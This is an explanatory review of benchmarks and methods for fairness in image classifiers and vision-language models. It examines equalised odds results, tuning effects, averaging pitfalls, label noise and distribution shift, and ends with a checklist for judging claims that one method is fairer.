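In 2020, Zeyu Wang and others published an influential comparison of fairness strategies for image models. One strategy, domain-independent training, gives each group its own output layer on top of shared image features. In 2021, Sangwon Jung and others proposed fair distillation (MFD), which trains a new model to imitate an existing one while making the features of different groups similar. According to Yang and colleagues, the MFD paper was one of those that measured the larger of the TPR and FPR differences. In 2022, Sungho Park and others proposed FSCL, which pulls together the features of images that have the same label but come from different groups.

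These papers did not support a clear overall conclusion. Yang and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that researchers had tested most methods on only one or two datasets, strongly favouring face datasets, and had usually reported only one or two fairness measures.

Later tests of MFD gave very different results under different set-ups. Yang and colleagues used its default settings and found a gap of 39.9 points for blond hair on CelebA. Jung and colleagues chose the settings that gave the smallest gap on validation images while keeping at least 98% of standard training's accuracy. They found a gap of 19.0 points for the same label, groups and formula. Tuning is the obvious explanation for the difference, although the studies also used different code and may have used different training images.

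Shared benchmarks were meant to remove such differences. MEDFAIR, which Zong, Yang and Hospedales published in 2023, compares methods on medical images only. NH-Fair followed in 2026 and covers medical images and faces, as well as vision-language models.

### How NH-Fair compares methods

NH-Fair reports results for 13 fairness methods, although the text gives the number as 12, and compares them with standard training. Five change the training data. For instance, RandAugment randomly alters the images, such as by rotating or shifting them, and resampling balances the groups. The other eight change the training process or the model's outputs. They include GapReg, which penalises group differences; LAFTR, which trains the model to hide group membership from an adversary; and OxonFair, which adjusts a trained model's outputs.

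Every method starts from a ResNet-18, a small image network, already trained on the general ImageNet collection. For each method and dataset, the developers tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network's weights) and the learning rate. The project took over 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

The developers chose the models to compare in two stages. In the first, they picked a standard model by finding the candidate whose group accuracies were closest, in straight-line distance, to the best accuracy any candidate reached in each group. Suppose three candidates have accuracies in groups A and B of 90% and 80%, 86% and 85%, and 84% and 86%. The best accuracies are 90% in group A and 86% in group B. The developers would pick the second candidate, because its distance from them is 4.1, compared with 6.0 for each of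 the others.

The second stage compares every version of a fairness method with that standard model on validation images. If some versions are more accurate for both groups, the developers choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. If there are none, they choose the one with the smallest gap among versions that are more accurate for the worse-served group but less accurate for the other. If there are none of those either, they choose the version closest to the standard model among those that are less accurate for both groups. For the medical datasets, they use AUC instead of accuracy.

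Neither stage considers equalised odds, and error rates can be very unequal even when the accuracy gap is small. On Waterbirds, the standard model's accuracy differs by only 2.9 points between the two backgrounds, but its TPR and FPR differences add up to an equalised odds score of 66.53 points. If both backgrounds have the same mix of birds, the two differences must change accuracy in opposite directions. The share of waterbirds that the model recognises must then differ by about 49 to 55 points between the backgrounds, and the share of landbirds by about 12 to 18 points. A developer who tuned the same methods for equalised odds might therefore get better equalised odds scores than NH-Fair reports.

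The results are averages of five runs. The runs appear to use different random splits of some datasets, because even vision-language models used without retraining get slightly different CelebA results from run to run. If so, the standard deviations include some of the noise from the choice of test images as well as from training.

To test for significance, the developers rank the methods on each dataset. They then apply a Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than expected by chance, and a Nemenyi test, which compares pairs of methods. They leave out OxonFair because it cannot handle FairFace's seven classes. With the remaining 13 entries and seven datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 6.9 places to be significantly different at the 5% level.

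This standard is very demanding. MCDP, another penalty method, has a better equalised odds score than standard training on all seven datasets, but ranks calculated from the published averages put it only 4.9 places ahead. A finding of "no significant difference" in NH-Fair is therefore weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

### What tuning changes

NH-Fair also varies the settings of standard training, and concludes that the choice of optimiser matters most. It compares how much the results vary across four optimisers, six batch sizes and four network sizes. The optimiser causes the largest variation in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure.

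The evidence is weaker for equalised odds alone. On CelebA, the four optimisers' average scores run from 79.27 to 81.91, but the standard deviation between runs reached 3.23 points, so chance alone could produce most of that spread. On Waterbirds, the optimiser mattered less than network size or batch size. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the score from 66.53 to 80.55, and cutting the batch size from 256 to 128 images raised it to 75.69. On CelebA, a larger network made no consistent difference.

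Starting from a network trained on ImageNet generally improved accuracy, especially on the smaller datasets, but did not reliably shrink the gap between groups. The method of choosing the final model made little difference in standard training. On CelebA, picking the most accurate model gave an equalised odds score of 81.89 instead of 81.91.

A badly tuned baseline can make a fairness method look better than it is. When introducing their method, Tan and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-18's AUC on HAM10000 differs by up to 13 points between younger and older patients. In NH-Fair, a tuned ResNet-18 has an average AUC difference of 4.1 points between age groups on the same dataset. Different test images could account for part of this discrepancy, but a method that reduced the difference to 5 points would improve on the first baseline and do worse than the second.

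### Results for trained models

The table gives NH-Fair's results for standard training and two of the fairness methods. The first number in each cell is accuracy, or AUC for the two medical datasets, and the second is the equalised odds score. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | Standard training | RandAugment | GapReg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 86.57 / 81.91 | 86.72 / 81.73 | 85.62 / 93.94 |
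| UTKFace | 92.75 / 97.62 | 93.19 / 97.62 | 92.53 / 98.10 |
| FairFace | 66.76 / 96.22 | 68.37 / 96.14 | 65.02 / 96.15 |
| FACET | 67.55 / 96.47 | 67.83 / 96.68 | 67.01 / 98.92 |
| HAM10000 | 88.35 / 86.79 | 89.09 / 88.43 | 84.97 / 98.15 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 89.74 / 94.92 | 91.29 / 95.61 | 89.59 / 95.47 |
| Waterbirds | 85.63 / 66.53 | 86.09 / 68.99 | 86.45 / 87.48 |

Standard training is hard to beat on both measures at once. RandAugment improves both on four of the seven datasets, and no other method does so on more than three. Several methods also take longer to run. On CelebA, LAFTR takes 176 seconds per round of training and testing, compared with 113 for standard training, and its equalised odds score is slightly lower.

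NH-Fair classifies RandAugment, which doesn't need group labels, as the only method that is more accurate for both groups on all seven datasets. Some gains are substantial, such as 1.6 points of accuracy on FairFace, but others are tiny, such as 0.15 points on CelebA, which is less than the standard deviation between runs.

The results do not support the developers' further claim that RandAugment "consistently delivers parity gains". The accuracy gap between groups is larger with RandAugment than with standard training on five of the seven datasets. Equalised odds scores change by −0.2 to +2.5 points, and the two largest increases, on HAM10000 and Waterbirds, are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. RandAugment is a reasonable way to improve accuracy without harming either group, but these results give no good reason to expect it to close an equalised odds gap.

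On CelebA, GapReg reduces the average of the TPR and FPR differences between groups from 18.1 to 6.1 points, while accuracy falls by about one point to 85.62%. That is still far above the roughly 68% that a model would reach by always answering "no". Accuracy falls in both groups, from 83.76% to 83.17% in the worse-served group and from 90.52% to 89.07% in the other. The published averages don't show how the TPR and FPR changed in each group, so it is unclear whether the change helped anyone. The score also varies so much between runs that some GapReg models are much less fair than the average suggests.

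On HAM10000, the same method's high score probably comes from runs that gave every lesion the same label.

FSCL does better than most fairness methods on the no-harm test, with higher accuracy or AUC for both groups on four datasets. On CelebA, its equalised odds score rises to 85.45, but its accuracy falls to 85.61%. Mixup and MCDP are the only other methods that score higher than standard training on equalised odds on CelebA, and both also lose accuracy.

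DFR, the last-layer method from Kirichenko and colleagues, was more accurate for both groups on all seven datasets during validation but on only two during testing.

### Thirteen methods with default settings

Yang and colleagues had made a similar comparison two years earlier. They also used a ResNet-18, but ran each of their 13 methods with the settings its own paper recommended and repeated every experiment ten times. Their datasets were CelebA (blond hair), UTKFace (sex) and CIFAR-10S, which contains ten kinds of object and uses colour or greyscale as the protected attribute.

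The table shows the larger of the TPR and FPR differences for six of the methods, in percentage points. For CIFAR-10S, the figure is an average over the ten classes.

| Method | CelebA, by sex | UTKFace, by race | UTKFace, by age | CIFAR-10S, by colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undersampling | 4.8 | 2.1 | 25.6 | 1.5 |
| Bias mimicking (sampling) | 24.7 | 2.4 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| Domain-independent training | 20.7 | 1.6 | 81.0 | 1.0 |
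| Fair distillation (MFD) | 39.9 | 4.9 | 26.5 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training | 49.5 | 23.4 | 86.3 | 28.2 |
| FAAP (alters the input image) | 52.4 | 16.6 | 73.4 | 8.2 |

No method was best in every test. Domain-independent training had the smallest gap of all 13 methods on CIFAR-10S and on UTKFace by race. But its gap was 81 points on UTKFace by age, where the images come from the same collection and the label is still sex. Testing the method only by race would not have revealed this gap.

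Undersampling, which discards images until the groups are balanced, had the smallest gap on the other two tasks. Yang and colleagues still prefer bias mimicking overall because it was the most accurate method on almost every dataset.

They also report that a method that does well on one fairness measure tends to do well on the others. The tendency has large exceptions. On UTKFace by age, domain-independent training had a TPR difference of only 8.6 points, so the 81-point gap came entirely from the FPR. Reporting only equal opportunity would have made this classifier look nearly fair.

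Yang and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training work worse than those that change the data or the training. The three post-processing methods they tested all add a pattern to the image to hide the person's group from the model. They did not test separate thresholds for each group or the repair Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, so their conclusion doesn't apply to every form of post-processing. Their fairness table has no column for standard training, so it doesn't show which methods reduced the gap and which made it worse.

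Default settings may explain some of the worst 2024 results. For predicting sex on UTKFace, the TPR and FPR differences between races averaged 22.2 points with adversarial training. NH-Fair's tuned adversarial method, LAFTR, averaged 2.6 points for the same label and attribute. The two methods differ in design and the studies used different numbers of training images, so tuning alone cannot explain the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the 2024 results show how the methods perform without tuning, and may understate how well they can perform.

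### Larger vision-language models

NH-Fair also tests 12 large vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. It does not train these models on the tasks. For CelebA, it asks them whether the person in the photograph has wavy hair. The table compares the smallest and largest versions in each of four families, with size in billions of parameters. It again gives accuracy first and the equalised odds score second.

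| Family | Smallest version | Largest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7: 50.21 / 88.81 | 34: 44.83 / 97.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7: 65.02 / 95.27 | 72: 68.76 / 92.69 |
| Gemma 3 | 4: 45.08 / 92.25 | 27: 74.04 / 92.76 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11: 82.04 / 86.63 | 90: 76.23 / 94.56 |

Model size has no consistent effect on fairness here. In three of the four families, the version with the better equalised odds score is less accurate. The larger LLaVA model has the best equalised odds score in the table but is wrong more than half the time. All 12 models are less accurate on this task than the small network with standard training, which reaches 86.57%.

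The results are better on UTKFace, where the models only have to tell women from men. All of them are at least 96% accurate, compared with 92.75% for standard training, and the best equalised odds score is 99.20. Perhaps the CelebA results are worse because "wavy" is harder to interpret, since a model that wasn't trained on CelebA's labels has no information about which hair the annotators counted as wavy rather than straight.

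The wording of the question can affect results more than the size of the model. When the developers rephrased the CelebA question, the equalised odds score of the smaller Llama 3.2 model rose from 86.63 to 92.56, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. For a medium-sized Gemma 3 model, another wording raised accuracy from 66.23% to 74.77% but widened the accuracy gap between women and men from 1.8 to 23.6 points. Evaluators should therefore report the exact prompt alongside the gap.

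When the developers asked for an open-ended description of the ethnic background of people in FairFace photographs, the two Llama 3.2 models refused 81% and 95% of the time. The developers excluded both models from that test because too few answers remained.

These models all date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may recognise hair, faces and birds much more accurately, so the scores above are not a good guide to the models available at the end of 2026. Sensitivity to wording is easy to recheck on any new model, because the check requires no training.

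### Faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

The benchmarks above test models on the same kind of image they learned from, but a hospital or company may need to use a model on images that differ from its training data. Lin and colleagues built Face4FairShifts to study what happens when the style of the images changes. It contains 100,000 faces in four visual domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and 30,000 of the photographs come from CelebA. At least three people labelled each image, and the majority decided the label.

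In the experiment most relevant here, Lin and colleagues compared six methods designed to stay fair when the domain changes, using models that predicted whether a person was elderly. They trained the models on three domains and tested them on the fourth, then averaged the results over the four possible test domains. They ran each method three times.

| Groups and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Equalised odds gap (points) |
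| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, FairFace | 82.1–92.4 | 10.2–14.0 |
| Sex, UTKFace and FairFace combined | 80.3–90.1 | 10.2–14.3 |
| Sex, Face4FairShifts | 74.6–82.3 | 13.2–15.4 |
| Race, UTKFace and FairFace combined | 72.8–79.1 | 11.3–17.3 |
| Race, Face4FairShifts | 69.1–74.5 | 14.5–17.7 |

Both accuracy and fairness tend to be worse on Face4FairShifts, and none of the six methods comes close to closing the gap. The change from photographs to cartoons is also visually larger than the changes between domains in the comparison datasets. The domains in FairFace are seven racial groups, and those in the combined dataset are its two source collections.

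The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap the change of domain causes, because the datasets also differ in labels, mix of people and difficulty, and the lower accuracy could itself produce larger gaps. A direct test would compare the gaps of two similar models on sketches, one trained on sketches and one not.

Lin and colleagues also present the small differences between methods on their dataset as a sign of stability, but these make it harder to choose a method. In the results by sex, all six methods are within 2.2 points of each other, and with three runs each it would be hard to say which is better.

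### Counterfactual fairness is not enough

A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction stays the same when only the protected attribute changes. Training for counterfactual fairness seems like a natural way to remove an equalised odds gap in image models, since a developer can edit a photograph so that a woman looks like a man and train the model to give both versions the same prediction. Earlier work on tabular data had found that counterfactual fairness implies equalised odds under certain conditions. Jung and colleagues tested whether this also holds for images.

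Jung and colleagues used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA and in LFW, another collection of faces. Five people checked each pair of images, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least three of them accepted, which left 230 images for CelebA and 144 for LFW. They measured counterfactual unfairness as the share of predictions that changed after the edit. They calculated the equalised odds gap separately on the original test images, as the largest difference between corresponding rates.

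| CelebA, blond hair | Accuracy (%) | Predictions that change (%) | Equalised odds gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 |
| Edited images added to training | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 |

Counterfactual pairing trains the model to treat each original image and its edited version alike. It cut the share of predictions that changed with the edit by three quarters, but the equalised odds gap grew by 3.9 points on CelebA and from 7.66 to 8.74 points on LFW, where the models predicted smiling. The CelebA increase would correspond to only about seven of the 180 blond men in the usual test set, so these results are better evidence that pairing fails to reduce the gap than that it widens it.

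Jung and colleagues' explanation is that some features correlate with sex without being caused by it. Hair length is their main example. The editor changes facial features such as the beard and jawline but is supposed to leave hair length unchanged, so a model can pass the counterfactual test and still rely on hair length.

Suppose 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair. A model recognises blond hair in 90% of those with long hair and 40% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. Changing a person's sex never changes the prediction, so the model is counterfactually fair. Its TPR is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85 for women and 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.45 for men, a gap of 40 percentage points.

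Jung and colleagues prove that the gap of a counterfactually fair model cannot exceed the model's sensitivity to such a feature, averaged over the other relevant parts of the image. In the example, this limit is 50 points, the difference between 90% and 40%. A sensitive model can still have a small gap. If women and men had long hair equally often, the gap would be zero.

In a test of this explanation, editing the hair length in CelebA images changed 15.3% of the standard model's predictions and 20.4% of those from the model trained with counterfactual pairing. Training the model to ignore facial signs of sex had apparently made it rely more on hair.

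Their own method, counterfactual distillation, trains a new model to match the standard model's average output for each original and its edited version. The new model's predictions changed for only 10.9% of the hair edits, and the equalised odds gap fell to 13.23 points, but accuracy also fell by 2.5 points. In the same comparison, fair distillation, the 2021 method, reached a gap of 19.00 points with 94.37% accuracy without using edited photographs, so part of the improvement may come from distillation itself.

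## Comparing methods across datasets and papers

A fairness method that closes the equalised odds gap on one image dataset may leave it unchanged or widen it on another. Researchers often compare the fairness of methods by averaging each method's results over several datasets, but a single dataset can largely determine the average.

### How one dataset decides the average

The table gives equalised odds scores from *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (NH-Fair) for standard training, the last-layer method DFR and the post-processing method OxonFair. Higher scores are better, and 100 means no gap.

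| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | OxonFair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 81.91 | 81.83 | 78.10 |
| UTKFace | 97.62 | 97.39 | 96.41 |
| FairFace | 96.22 | 95.81 | – |
| FACET | 96.47 | 96.82 | 83.40 |
| HAM10000 | 86.79 | 91.25 | 99.27 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 94.92 | 94.30 | 99.26 |
| Waterbirds | 66.53 | 97.79 | 94.99 |
| Mean of all seven | 88.6 | 93.6 | – |
| Mean without Waterbirds | 92.3 | 92.9 | – |

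DFR's average fairness score is five points higher than standard training's, with 90% of its total improvement coming from Waterbirds. Without that dataset, its lead is 0.6 points. This lead is uncertain because other tables in the same paper list standard training's score on HAM10000 as 88.17, which would reduce the lead to 0.3. DFR scores higher than standard training on only three of the seven datasets, and on FACET the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

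The mean puts DFR ahead of standard training, but their average ranks are almost tied, at 7.2 and 7.5, among the 13 entries that cover all seven datasets. The mean also puts DFR ahead of MCDP, a penalty method with a mean of 93.1, although MCDP scores higher on six of the seven datasets. Those higher scores don't make MCDP the better choice, because its accuracy on CelebA is six points below that of standard training and its HAM10000 models probably give nearly the same output for every image.

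OxonFair's results vary even more. Compared with standard training, its score is 12.5 points higher on HAM10000 and 13.1 points lower on FACET. Over the six datasets it can handle, it scores 91.9, compared with 87.4 for standard training. Without Waterbirds, it scores 91.3, compared with 91.5 for standard training.

### Why the order changes

The score under standard training limits how much a method can gain. On UTKFace, standard training already scores 97.62 out of 100, so a method can gain at most 2.4 points, compared with 33.5 on Waterbirds. Waterbirds accounts for 42% of the possible improvement across the seven datasets, so a plain average gives it far more influence than its apparent one-seventh share.

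Percentages do not solve this problem, because they exaggerate changes in small gaps. GapReg cuts the gap by 2.5 points on FACET and by 12 points on CelebA, but the percentage cuts are similar, at 69% and 66%. Percentages also depend on the order of calculation. DFR's gap is 44% smaller than standard training's if one averages the gaps across datasets first, but 15% smaller if one calculates a percentage for each dataset and averages those. On the median dataset, DFR's gap is 0.4% larger.

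Base rates and task difficulty affect the starting gap, even on the same photographs. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, trained standard models on three CelebA labels and compared women with men. The table shows the equalised odds gap, which appears to be the sum of the TPR and FPR differences.

| CelebA label | Accuracy (%) | Difference in positive prediction rates (points) | Equalised odds gap (points) |
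| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attractive | 78.2 | 52.4 | 70.8 |
| Wavy hair | 82.5 | 33.9 | 52.7 |
| Smiling | 90.0 | 14.1 | 7.0 |

The gap is ten times larger for "attractive" than for "smiling". Gaps are larger for harder labels and for labels that the model predicts at very different rates for women and men. A method that removes seven points would close the gap for "smiling" but barely reduce it for "attractive".

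Misleading backgrounds are also easier to correct for. Of NH-Fair's 13 fairness methods, 10 improve both accuracy and the equalised odds score on Waterbirds, and none does on CelebA. One likely reason is that about 74% of the Waterbirds training images share one type of background, compared with 50% of the test images. Balancing the training images therefore makes them more like the test images, which should raise both accuracy and fairness. NH-Fair splits the datasets of people at random, so their training and test images have about the same mix of groups, and balancing gives no such advantage.

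DFR suits Waterbirds particularly well, because it assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the birds and only needs to stop relying on the background.

OxonFair's reversal probably has other causes. On HAM10000, its differences in positive prediction rates, TPR and FPR add up to only 2.1 points. If malignancy is three times as common in the older patients, differences this small mean that the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 12 points, so the decisions are close to useless despite an AUC of 88.46. On FACET, standard training has a small gap mainly because the model has learned so little. OxonFair raises accuracy there by half a point but predicts "visible" at rates that differ by 16 points between the sexes. Its score also has a standard deviation of 9.3 points over five runs.

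When tuning OxonFair, NH-Fair chose among five combinations of objective and constraint. Only one aims at equalised odds, and the others aim at overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy, the accuracy gap or demographic parity. The tuning could have picked a different goal for each dataset, in which case the OxonFair results in the table come from several different methods.

### FFB and the choice of datasets

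The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) compares methods that change the training process. It covers 14 tabular and image datasets and a collection of online comments, with up to two protected attributes each. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, which took 14,428 GPU hours. They prepared the data the same way for every method and varied the strength of its fairness term, for instance testing 14 values for the penalties on group differences.

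One reason to prepare data the same way across papers is that published results on the same dataset often disagree. In five papers, accuracy on the Adult census data ranged from about 0.68 to 0.85. A fairness improvement at 0.68 accuracy is hard to compare with one at 0.85.

The same problem occurs with images. For wavy hair on CelebA, FFB reports a gap of 52.7 points for standard training. In NH-Fair, the TPR and FPR differences for the same label and groups add up to 36.2 points. FFB shrinks the photographs to 48 by 48 pixels, while NH-Fair uses 224 by 224 and a network already trained on other images. A researcher who compared NH-Fair's baseline with FFB's could report a 31% reduction in unfairness without using any fairness method.

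Han and colleagues also checked whether standard datasets show a stable gap. They trained standard models ten times, with different data splits and seeds, for each of 29 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They judged seven combinations unsuitable for testing fairness because the bias was too small, and three more unstable because it varied too much between runs. On the German credit data, for example, the equalised odds gap between the sexes was 14.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.6. With so much variation, a method could appear to halve the gap by chance. All ten of these combinations come from tabular datasets rather than image datasets.

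Their verdicts seem to rely mostly on demographic parity, so they are not a safe guide for equalised odds. One of the seven rejected combinations uses census data to predict employment and compares the sexes. Its positive prediction rates differ by only 0.6 points, but its equalised odds gap is 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, making it one of the most stable gaps in the benchmark. The paper advises readers to choose a fairness measure that suits their application.

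HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and group membership, ranks first overall in FFB's best-known ranking. However, that ranking uses demographic parity and a related measure, and HSIC does relatively worse on images. FFB's pooled comparison for equalised odds includes only two penalty methods and standard training, so it cannot show whether HSIC would rank first there too. The pooled plots also divide each gap by the gap under standard training, so they have the same drawback as percentages.

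### How the framing of a problem changes the ranking

The ranking of two methods on a single dataset can also change when researchers define the problem differently. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* that this limits the practical value of looking for the best method on each dataset. Their benchmark covers ten methods and lets the user vary how groups are defined, which fairness criterion applies and whether the output is a decision or a score. It also records whether a method changes the data, the training or the finished model's outputs. All six datasets are tabular, one with records of 856 school pupils and five from American census surveys. The rankings may therefore not hold for images, although researchers face the same choices about how to define the problem there.

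Group definitions alone can reverse an order. Suppose two hypothetical methods produce these TPRs for patients with lighter, medium and darker skin, with equal numbers of cancers in the medium and darker groups:

| | Lighter | Medium | Darker | Gap with medium and darker merged | Gap with three groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method X | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Method Y | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

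Method X looks fairer than method Y when patients are divided into two groups, but less fair when they are divided into three, because merging groups hides how badly method X serves patients with darker skin. Many fairness methods accept only two groups, so a benchmark with more groups has to merge them or leave those methods out.

Comparing methods on one criterion favours those designed for it. According to Defrance and colleagues, only two of their ten methods can target equalised odds, and three can target only equal positive prediction rates. When base rates differ, methods like these three may work exactly as intended and still score badly on equalised odds.

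The ranking can also depend on whether researchers compare the groups' average scores or their error rates at a threshold.

If a hospital cannot find out each new patient's group, it should compare only methods that don't need this information, however well the others score.

### Gaps measured against unreliable labels

Most comparisons on CelebA treat the dataset's labels as correct. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) measured how often two annotators agreed when they independently judged 40 attributes in 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images. It sorts the attributes into three bands, with agreement of at least 95%, between 85% and 95%, and 85% or less. Even at 95% agreement, the annotators disagree on 50 of every 1,000 images. Label errors at that rate could noticeably change the TPR for a group as small as the 180 blond men in the usual test set.

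*MAAD-Face* (2020) compared the labels in several face datasets with the judgements of human evaluators. CelebA's labels were 85% accurate overall. Fourteen of the 40 attributes were more than 90% accurate, and two were below 70%. When CelebA labelled a face as having an attribute, the evaluators agreed 83% of the time. LFW, the other face dataset in Jung and colleagues' counterfactual fairness experiment, had less accurate labels, with most attributes below 80%.

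The effect on a measured gap depends on whether the label errors differ between groups. Let π be the share of a group's recorded positives that are truly positive. If the label errors are otherwise unrelated to the classifier's errors, then:

measured TPR = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Suppose a classifier has true TPRs of 0.90 and 0.78 in groups A and B, and true FPRs of 0.10 and 0.14. If π is 0.83 in both groups, the measured TPR gap is 9.3 points instead of 12. If π is 0.83 in group A and 0.95 in group B, the measured gap is only 1.6 points. If π is 0.90 in one group and 0.75 in the other, even a perfect classifier has a measured gap of 15 points. In practice, a network may also learn some of the annotators' mistakes and so agree with the labels more often than the formula predicts.

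For a disputed label, a smaller gap may therefore only mean that the model has copied the annotators' habits more evenly.

Biased labels can also change which method looks best. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 856 students in which annotators had guessed who would pass an exam. The researchers who collected the guesses had prompted the annotators in a way that biased them against male students. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on the guesses and tested them against the real exam results. Their method, which includes an estimate of how often the annotators wrongly changed a label, beat the other fairness methods on this test. When they scored the same models against the guesses, the other methods wrongly appeared to do better.

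They also studied CelebA's "mouth slightly open" label, for which a corrected version exists. When tested on corrected labels, a ResNet-50 trained on them had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) about 10% higher than one trained on the original labels. The errors in the original labels were related to smiling, image blur and high cheekbones. If women smile more often than men in the photographs, for example, the label errors will probably differ by sex.

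Corrected labels are rare, but researchers can look for labels that may be wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes an audit that trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest and finds where its confident predictions disagree with the labels. It then compares the rate of disagreement between groups. The paper applies this to individual pixels and notes that similar tools exist for classification. The disagreements may be the model's mistakes rather than the annotators', so someone still has to examine a sample of the images. Relabelling test images in the smallest groups is most useful for comparing methods, because a few errors there change the gap most.

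### When a closed gap reopens on new data

A hospital will use a classifier on images that no benchmark contains. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested whether models stay fair on new data, using images of skin, eyes and chests, including six chest X-ray datasets from different countries. Correcting a model's use of demographic information could make it both accurate and fair on the kind of data it was trained on, but those models were often no longer the fairest on data from other hospitals. Models whose internal features held less information about patients' demographics tended to keep their fairness better.

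That finding suggests a way to choose between models before deployment, but it cannot guarantee equal error rates. A gap can reopen even if the model contains no information about the group. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of advanced melanomas and 60% of early ones, regardless of the patient's group. At the first hospital, half of the melanomas in each group are early, so the TPR is 0.775 in both groups. At a second hospital, 80% of group B's melanomas are early, while group A's mix is unchanged. Group B's TPR falls to 0.67, which is 10.5 points below group A's.

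A change in the images can do the same. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for malignant lesions and −1 for benign ones, in both groups. With a threshold of zero, the TPR is 0.84 and the FPR is 0.16 in both groups. If a new camera lowers the scores for darker skin (group B) by 0.5, group B's TPR drops to 0.69 and its FPR to 0.07. New thresholds for group B could correct this, but only after somebody notices the change and collects enough diagnoses to measure it.

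A change in base rates alone does not reopen the equalised odds gap if the lesions look the same as before, but it does change the predictive values.

Later papers reviewed in NH-Fair also suggest identifying the change in the data before choosing a correction. Schrouff and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should consider what causes the link between groups and labels before they balance a dataset. Roschewitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that the right correction depends on the kind of shift between datasets. A method that works best against one kind of shift may therefore work poorly against another, so a hospital cannot tell which method to use from an average over benchmark datasets.

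### How to judge a claim that one method is fairer

Before accepting such a claim, a reader can check these points in order:

1. Both methods should predict the same label for the same groups, and the researchers should calculate the gap with the same formula and the same rule for choosing thresholds.
2. The training and test images should be the same, as should the image size and any earlier training of the network. It is safer to rerun a rival method than to copy its figures from another paper.
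3. Each method, including standard training, should get a similar number of tuning attempts. The rule for picking the final model should suit the claim.
4. The methods should have similar accuracy when the researchers compare their gaps. On FairFace, for instance, DFR is 3.6 points less accurate than standard training. The TPR and FPR of each group are also needed to rule out a nearly constant classifier.
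5. The results should appear separately for each dataset, with the variation between runs. If the paper also gives an average, the reader can recalculate it with each dataset left out in turn.
6. The researchers should rank the methods on each dataset and test whether the ranks differ by more than chance. A pooled mean alone is not sufficient evidence.
7. If the claim concerns real use, the researchers should test both methods on images from another source and check a sample of the labels in each group.

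Seven datasets are very few for the sixth check. If one method beats another on all seven, a sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of 0.016. That is convincing for a single comparison planned in advance, but researchers who compare 12 methods with standard training need a p-value of about 0.004 for each one to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. Reaching that threshold takes at least nine datasets, with the same winner on all of them. Three labels from CelebA should not count as three independent datasets, because they share the same faces and annotators.

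The claim that DFR is fairer than standard training does reasonably well on the first three checks, since NH-Fair gave both methods the same data and a similar tuning budget. It fails the fifth and sixth, because DFR's average lead depends on Waterbirds and the ranks are almost tied. The results support the narrower claim that DFR greatly reduces the gap on Waterbirds while raising accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8%.
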